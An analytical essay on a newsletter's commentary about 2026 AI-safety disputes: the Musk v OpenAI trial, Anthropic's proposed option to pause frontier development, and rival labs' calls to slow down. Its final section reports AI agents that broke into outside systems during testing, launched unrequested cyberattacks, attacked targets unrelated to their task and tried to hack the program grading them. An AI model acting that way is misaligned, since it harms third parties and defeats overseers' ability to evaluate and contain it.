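Many of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the people building it, which is awkward for Montgomery, who distrusts tech executives. In the spring of 2026, he wrote about Musk's claim in court that OpenAI had betrayed its duty to humanity, and about Anthropic's call for the world to have a way of pausing AI development. In both cases, much of his commentary was about the motives of those giving the warning.

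### Musk v OpenAI

OpenAI promised at its founding to build AI for the benefit of humanity, so the lawsuit over its change into a business could have been a chance to debate whom AI should serve. Montgomery complained on 28 April that the trial was instead about money and grudges and would teach the public little. Montgomery added that Musk was "no messenger for AI safety", given Grok's sexualised images and the pollution complaints against xAI.

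The newsletter expects a lot of a trial. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged Musk and the charity he gave money to. Even a complete victory for him would have bound only OpenAI and would not have settled whom Google's or Anthropic's models should serve.

Montgomery also reached this verdict in the first days of a three-week trial, before Altman testified on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central dispute by then as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Altman told the court that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed without a for-profit structure. His answer is self-serving, but it does address Montgomery's question, because if AI costs this much to build, the people who pay for it will have a large say in whom it serves. And when so few people control the leading companies,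 evidence about their characters, however petty it sounds, has some bearing on how AI is governed.

Musk's record at xAI is a good reason to doubt that he would have run OpenAI more safely, but it isn't evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises. A rival with a grudge can be right about a breach of trust, and a court can check his claim by making both sides hand over their emails. His motives matter more when the court chooses a remedy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he wanted Altman removed, which would have helped xAI whether or not it helped humanity.

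The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and had less personal interest in the outcome than Musk, had already looked at the same question. They negotiated conditions with OpenAI and let its restructuring go ahead in October 2025. After that, few people other than Musk had both a reason to sue and the money to do it, so anyone who wanted a court to examine the change more or less had to accept him as the plaintiff.

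On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. He planned to appeal, and the two sides disagreed about whether the verdict was a technicality. Montgomery's follow-up edition said the verdict left open how to govern AI, how to make it safe, and whether so few people should have so much power over it. That was correct, but the jury left the question of OpenAI's mission unanswered because of a deadline, not for the reason Montgomery had given in April. Musk's motives may have mattered indirectly, since someone who cared mainly about the mission might have gone to court sooner.

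### Anthropic beside the Pope

Montgomery was gentler with Anthropic in the 2 June edition. He wrote about Chris Olah, a co-founder who studies what happens inside AI models, appearing beside Pope Leo, and included the views of both critics and admirers of the alliance. They disagreed over whether a technology company was gaining influence with the Church or the two really shared an ethical outlook.

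Both could be true. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing and was in court with the Trump administration, so appearing with the Pope helped it more than any advertisement could. But his encyclical warned about harms caused by Anthropic's own industry, so it was an odd endorsement. The alliance would mean more if Anthropic gave something up because of it, and a joint appearance can't show whether it did.

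### The option to pause

Two days later Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the post that Montgomery attacked the following week. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how far the company's models have taken over the work of making new models. If the trend continues, they write, an AI system could eventually design and develop its own successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. Today's models rarely misbehave, but Favaro and Clark fear that misbehavior could compound as models build other models, until people lose control of them.

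They say the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most capable models. A pause would require several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. If a system for checking existed and other leading developers verifiably slowed down, Anthropic "expects" that it would too.

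So Anthropic neither paused nor asked anyone else to pause that week. News reports tended to obscure this. Fortune (2026), for example, said the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

Montgomery's reply, in the edition of 9 June, had four premises:

1. A freeze would suit whichever company was in the lead, and that was Anthropic.
2. The call came days after Anthropic had filed for its IPO.
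3. A company that professes to fear its own product is advertising how powerful the product is.
4. People who were truly afraid would stop.

Together they are supposed to make us doubt that Anthropic means what it says.

Anthropic was ahead by valuation, and a freeze would presumably have protected its lead over OpenAI. Favaro and Clark come close to conceding this when they write that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is, but they have in mind labs at or near the frontier. A freeze would have weakened Anthropic's position against almost everyone else. Companies some months behind, including the Chinese developers Montgomery wrote about in July, could carry on until they had nearly caught up, and Anthropic's customers would then have less reason to pay its prices. Its investors had also paid for growth that better models were supposed to bring.

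The timing is weak evidence because Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years, and at least some of the work on the post came well before the filing. The post uses a staff poll from March and figures from May. But Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, like Montgomery, thought Anthropic had its coming IPO in mind. According to Outlook Business, he told people not to expect a pause, saying the company wanted them to discuss an option it did not plan to take.

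Marcus's version of the criticism is harder to answer, because under the promise's conditions Anthropic gives up nothing until someone has built a way for rival labs in rival countries to check on each other. But the post also commits Anthropic to research on such a system. If that research has produced little in a year or two, Marcus will look right.

Parts of the post read like advertising. The post reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. It also describes a test of speeding up the code used to train a small model. Anthropic's best model in May 2025 made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times faster. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the company was hyping its capabilities to investors, though he thought the productivity gains were probably real.

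However, the post also includes details that an advertiser would have left out. It says that its most striking figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports a test in which Claude proposed the next step in research sessions that had gone off course, and another Claude model judged its suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. A footnote adds that when the researcher had chosen well, the figure was only about 20%. The post can be both good publicity and broadly accurate, and Montgomery's premise concerns only whether it is good publicity. The Council on Foreign Relations called the report arguably the most important of that month's many Anthropic developments.

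### Would frightened people stop?

The last premise matters most, since it is the only one that compares what Anthropic says with what it does. Events on the day of the edition, 9 June, seemed to support it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, and made it free to paying subscribers for twelve days, according to the podcast *Slow Takes Ep. 15* (2026). David Sacks had already made the same complaint on X, writing that Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons and then raced ahead anyway.

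Anthropic answers that stopping alone would not remove the danger. Favaro and Clark say that one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less, because the others would continue. Similarly, a fishing captain who wants a quota to save the stock may still go out, because if he stayed in harbour while the other boats fished, he would lose his income and the fish would still disappear. Anthropic's continued work on AI therefore does not prove that its warnings are insincere.

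Anthropic goes further than the captain, because it has long argued that cautious companies should be at the front of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "middle way". It argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. A careful company should therefore succeed commercially and make others compete with it on safety.

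This position is coherent, and people can hold it sincerely, but it excuses almost anything. Every leading lab can say that it is more careful than the next one, and no release, however hasty, would contradict the position. It also doesn't explain the twelve free days, since a company can stay at the frontier without giving its newest model to as many people as possible in the first two weeks. Montgomery's premise doesn't prove insincerity, but it would have been a good reason to ask why Anthropic needed to go this fast.

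*Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, tested Amodei's position without guessing at his motives. It took his predictions at face value and compared them with the laws he supported. If binding rules might be necessary within a year, it argued, then asking for transparency first and binding rules later was a reckless bet, given that California's fairly mild transparency law had arrived almost three years after ChatGPT. By June, Anthropic was calling for binding audits of the most capable models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported, which narrowed the gap between his predictions and the laws he supported. Transformer's kind of criticism can account for that change, whereas an argument from motive would have treated the new policy as more of the same.

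Montgomery's June edition calls Anthropic's conscience the only check on AI's growth, then gives reasons to doubt that conscience. Together, these claims would strongly support an outside check, because if the only existing one is unreliable, there is in effect none. But Montgomery directs his suspicion at the one company that was asking for outside limits, however self-interestedly.

The "only check" claim was too strong anyway, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed three days later. Favaro and Clark mention other things that could slow AI development, such as shortages of chips and electricity. None of these was designed to make AI safe, and a government that intervenes case by case, as Axios described, may not intervene in the right case. But they do slow development without depending on anyone's conscience.

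### Rivals join the call

The discussion changed on September 12, when Amodei published his essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed on the need for a slower pace.

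If a slowdown mainly suited the leader, the companies trailing it should have objected. Their support therefore counts against Montgomery's first premise, but not by much. They gave up nothing by posting on X, and all four men were at companies near the front, so a slowdown that also held back newcomers could suit the whole group. Montgomery could fairly have quoted Amodei, who writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

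Sacks said he supported any company that slowed down because its own models scared it, but told the labs to stop pretending they needed permission, or an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, quotes his reply at length. Sacks also thought the labs had ordinary business reasons for caution, since they could face enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

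The antitrust worry is legitimate. An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly would normally be suspected of being collusion, and Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants would need government support. But Sacks's advice to slow down alone repeats Montgomery's fourth premise. Sacks used it to oppose an approval process for AI models, while Montgomery had used it in an edition that complained of Trump's lack of interest in restraining AI. Because the premise supports both positions equally well, it doesn't help much in deciding what the rules should be.

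Amodei did commit Anthropic, without waiting for other companies, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This answers part of the charge that Anthropic only offers to act if others do. However, it does not slow AI development, and Sacks disputed that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, was independent of the company. One Anthropic employee had met Montgomery's test in full by quitting over safety concerns a few days before the essay came out. That person's sincerity is hard to question, but Anthropic continued building models.

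In November Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Amodei had answered that charge in August, when he told critics that it depends on what the regulation contains. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, he said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies, including itself. The content of the regulation is the right test, and the November plan does reasonably well on it, because a company hoping to capture its regulator would not usually offer it the power to stop the company's main activity. But much would depend on the details, especially who appoints the evaluators and how small a developer must be to be exempt.

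Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, probably makes the best version of Montgomery's case. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing its IPO and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he argues that the industry should not police itself, whether Amodei is frightened, calculating or both. Unlike Montgomery's June argument, Karpf's does not depend on Anthropic being insincere.

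It is unclear whether Montgomery has changed his mind since June. The 20 October edition, about letting tech billionaires shape the world, dealt with a similar subject to Karpf's essay, but someone else may have hosted it.

### When AI systems act on their own

TechScape has also covered the danger itself, with much less suspicion. The 12 May edition included warnings from researchers and cybersecurity firms about AI systems that could copy themselves and hack on an industrial scale. The 18 August edition, hosted by Montgomery, discussed cases in which AI agents made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems during testing.

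Entman's four parts of a frame show how far these editions are from the pause commentary. In June the problem was Anthropic's self-serving talk, the causes were its IPO and its rivalry with OpenAI, and the judgement was that the company was hypocritical. The remedy, if there was one, was for Anthropic to stop. In May the problem was the hacking itself. The causes were the rapid spread of AI and the growing power of models specialised for cyber work, and criminals and state-linked groups were already using commercial models. The tone was more alarmed than accusing, and the closest thing to a remedy was the White House review of new models, which the edition also discussed.

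This difference is partly reasonable, because the May warnings did not come from a company about to sell shares in the thing it was warning about. But cybersecurity firms sell protection against hackers, so they also profit from fear. If Anthropic's professed fear is advertising, readers should discount theirs as well.

Unlike the two earlier editions, August's could cite incidents at the AI companies themselves. These incidents made the June warning more believable, but they also made Anthropic less believable because its own models were among those that had broken out. Amodei acknowledges this in his essay, though he calls Anthropic's incidents less severe than OpenAI's.

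The edition presented the July cases as a cybersecurity story about "private attacks". It combined them with Trump's new policy of letting companies carry out cyber-operations against foreign criminals. Its concern was that businesses with powerful AI tools could become attackers and make competition between the US and China more dangerous. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had described the July cases as models escaping from internal testing. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face case is closer to the *AISN* description. He says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

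These descriptions imply different remedies. If the problem is companies using AI to attack people, the government can restrict what companies may do, or at least stop encouraging them. Such restrictions would do little to stop an agent from attacking a target nobody chose. To prevent that, developers would need better ways to train and contain their models, and perhaps more time to find them, which Anthropic said in June that it wanted.
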